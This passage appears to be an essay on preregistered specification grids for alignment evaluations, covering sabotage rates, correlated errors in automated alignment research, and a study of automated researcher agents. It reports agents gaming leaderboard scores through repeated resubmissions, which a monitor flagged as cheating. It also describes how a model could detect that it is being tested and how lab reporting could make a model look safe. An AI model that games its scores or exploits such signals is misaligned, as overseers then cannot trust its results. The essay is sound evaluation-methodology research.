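An outsider who can't rerun every analysis can still choose which ones to rerun. dyb's blog post *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap* summarises a working paper of the same title by Nic Fishman of Harvard and Gabriel Sekeres of Cornell, who asked how journals should respond when authors can search through specifications with almost no effort. They compared a 14-minute reproduction by AI agents with the fastest human reanalysis in a replication project, which took 40 hours, and concluded that testing had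 become about 172 times faster.

The median paper in their economics sample reported 50 regressions. Under their model, a paper would need nearly 7,000 favourable results to keep the share of false findings at 5% after such a fall in cost. According to dyb, they present this number to illustrate why counting robustness checks no longer works, not as a proposal. It rests on a single timing of one company's models. They recommend a procedure close to a preregistered grid, in which authors commit to a list of every reasonable specification before seeing the outcomes, a separate agent checks the list, and the software runs only what is on it.

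Sekeres explains the underlying argument in a separate note, *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*. To use invented numbers, suppose that a reasonable test gives a favourable result 5% of the time when the hypothesis is false and 50% of the time when it is true. The tests are independent, and a journal asks authors for five favourable results.

- An author who can afford 10 tests will find five favourable ones 62% of the time if the hypothesis is true, and less than 0.01% of the time if it is false. The five results are strong evidence.
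- An author who can afford 200 tests will almost always find five if the hypothesis is true, and 97% of the time if it is false. The same five results are now almost worthless.

Suppose the journal instead picks five tests at random from a list fixed in advance and accepts a paper when at least two of the five are favourable. It will accept 81% of true hypotheses and 2% of false ones, whether the author ran 10 tests or 200.

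Real specifications overlap, so five of them provide less evidence than five independent tests. Sekeres also stresses that the audit works only if the author cannot shape the list. An author who leaves out unfavourable specifications before submitting the list will pass a random audit of the rest.

Audits would suit the expensive parts of an alignment experiment. The invented sabotage grid needs 72 sets of 200 answers. After the lab submitted its report, an outside evaluator could pick five sets at random and collect 200 new answers for each, 1,000 in total. Large differences from the reported rates would show a problem with the report. The evaluator could also add its own scenario set to test whether the lab's list was too narrow.

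### "The model can" and "the model does not"

Most multiverse analyses test whether an effect exists. Alignment researchers also need to know whether a model ever behaves in a certain way, and a median is a poor guide to that. If a model sabotages no tasks under 11 system prompts and 30% of tasks under a twelfth, its median sabotage rate is zero even though it can sabotage tasks.

A researcher needs only one valid specification to show that a model can do something. The replications that disputed gradient descent's advantage over Adam worked the same way. Bell and colleagues call this proof by existence and point out that it shows little about what happens in general. A specification isn't valid if the grader misread the transcripts, or if the prompt orders the model to sabotage its task, because that tests obedience.

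A researcher who claims that the model does not do something has to report the worst case, which is 30% in this example. The choice of summary also affects how easily somebody can manipulate the grid:

| Change to the grid | Effect on the median | Effect on the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Add many harmless prompts | makes the model look safer | none |
| Remove the worst prompt | little or none | makes the model look safer |
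| Add prompts that demand misbehaviour | makes the model look more dangerous | makes the model look more dangerous |

A worst-case summary therefore protects against padding by a lab that wants to release its model, but not against trimming. A critic can also abuse it by adding extreme prompts, so the registered plan needs to define which prompts are realistic.

The worst result in a grid also tends to look worse than it is. Suppose the true sabotage rate is 2% under all 12 prompts, and the lab collects 200 answers for each. Chance alone will typically push the highest of the 12 measured rates to about 3.5%. The lab should therefore collect new answers for the worst specification before it reports a rate. Similarly, the worst specification in the honesty example has a rise of 2.3 points with a standard error of about 5.3, so the data don't show that training made the model more deceptive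 under that specification. The lab hasn't established an improvement there either.

Even if none of 200 answers contains sabotage, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, because the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers. A lab that wants to claim a rate below 1% under every listed prompt needs about 300 answers per prompt, none containing sabotage.

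Selective reporting can also favor null results, the opposite of the bias that psychologists worried about. A researcher who wants a publishable discovery looks for a small p-value, while a lab that wants to call its model safe would prefer a large one, which it can get from a small sample or a noisy grader. Corrections for multiple testing make this worse. With 12 specifications, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.004 before the lab had to concede that the model misbehaves under any of them. In a safety test, a preregistered plan should fix the sample size and the highest rate of misbehavior the lab will accept, so that weak data count against the claim of safety.

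All of this applies only to the prompts and scenarios on the list. A grid can turn up a counterexample to the claim that a model never does something, but it can't prove the claim, because the model may behave differently in a situation nobody listed.

### Correlated errors and proxies

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research and help assess whether each new generation of agents is safe. They argue that even if the agents are not secretly sabotaging the work, the research could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe.

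Nobody can measure the alignment of a powerful model directly, because researchers can't put the model where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Instead, they use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity, and judge what the results imply. Experiments eventually corrected physicists who believed in the luminiferous aether, but an alignment team that makes a similar mistake may release a misaligned model before anyone discovers the error.

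The other reason is that errors in different pieces of research are correlated. The agents share weights and training data, the people who review their work share biases, and the studies share methods and assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence a model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models acquire their behaviour.

Suppose each of the ten papers has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about one in ten million (0.2^10). But if the theory they share has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten are wrong whenever it is, that chance is at least 10%.

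Specifications in a grid share far more assumptions than ten separate papers do, so the same problem applies to them more strongly. A grid helps when someone can name the shared assumption and turn it into an analytic choice. For example, a lab can add human labels if it suspects that its graders miss the same lies, or add another kind of honesty test if it doubts the one it has.

Running more specifications does not fix an assumption that nobody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. If the lab's code used that file throughout the sabotage experiment, all 4,320 specifications would have the same flaw and could all indicate that the model is safe. Preregistration would not help either, because the plan would describe the same code. A person reading the code might notice, but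 Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to catch fewer such mistakes as agents produce more research. They also expect training for human approval to leave mainly the errors that people tend to overlook.

Preregistration does help researchers judge what a proxy result means. If a lab records in advance which honesty score would count against its model, it can't decide after a bad score that the test was unrealistic. But recording a threshold doesn't make the score a better measure of honesty.

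### How automated researchers chose their best methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, limited their agents to problems that researchers can already measure. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and invented ways of training small models to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Model usage cost about $4 an hour per agent, or up to about $960 per failure.

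The process combined a kind of preregistration with full records and held-out tests:

1. Before training, the agent described its method in a short paper without results, and the system froze the text. AI monitors checked the code against the rules and against the paper. If the agent changed the code, it needed new approval.
2. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks and posted the score on a leaderboard. The agents knew which benchmarks these were but never saw the test questions.
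3. For further tests, Chen and colleagues took the leading methods and picked the one with the best score on a held-out benchmark. The agents did not know that this benchmark existed.
4. They tested the chosen method with Petri, a tool that holds simulated conversations with a model to provoke misbehaviour. They did not use Petri to choose any method. They also tried the method on larger models.

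Freezing each description prevented the agents from inventing a rationale afterwards, but it couldn't prevent selection among the descriptions. The researchers concede that their best result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and therefore biased upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 3 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it was.

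The held-out benchmark removes most of this bias, and the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten failures. Choosing among the leading methods by their held-out scores introduces a smaller bias, so Chen and colleagues treat the held-out benchmark as a validation set and Petri as the real test. Under Petri, the chosen method did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length.

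The complete records also showed agents selecting for luck by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a higher score. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of these involved such resubmissions, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported method. The resubmitted methods had frozen descriptions too, so registration alone would not have caught them.

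The scoring rule has some of the advantages of a worst-case summary. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 43%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 63%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which is some evidence that varied measures provide protection.

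This design still has the problems that Bowkis and colleagues describe. The benchmarks and Petri are proxies. At least one of the monitors was a copy of the model it monitored, so the two may miss the same things. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and they warn that an agent that optimizes harder for its score could overfit the held-out data or cherry-pick runs.

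They also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This time the agent optimised directly for the Petri score. The best of more than 50 attempts scored 65%, close to the released model's 72%. Because they used Petri both to choose the best attempt and to score it, the 65% is probably somewhat too high, and Petri was no longer an unseen test.

A preregistered grid would be most useful after the agents have finished searching for a method. They could try as many methods as they liked, and the lab would then register a grid of new scenarios, graders and training seeds before testing the chosen method. The most valuable option in that grid would be a set of scenarios written by people outside the project, because the agents could not have optimised for it and the writers would be less likely to share the agents' assumptions.
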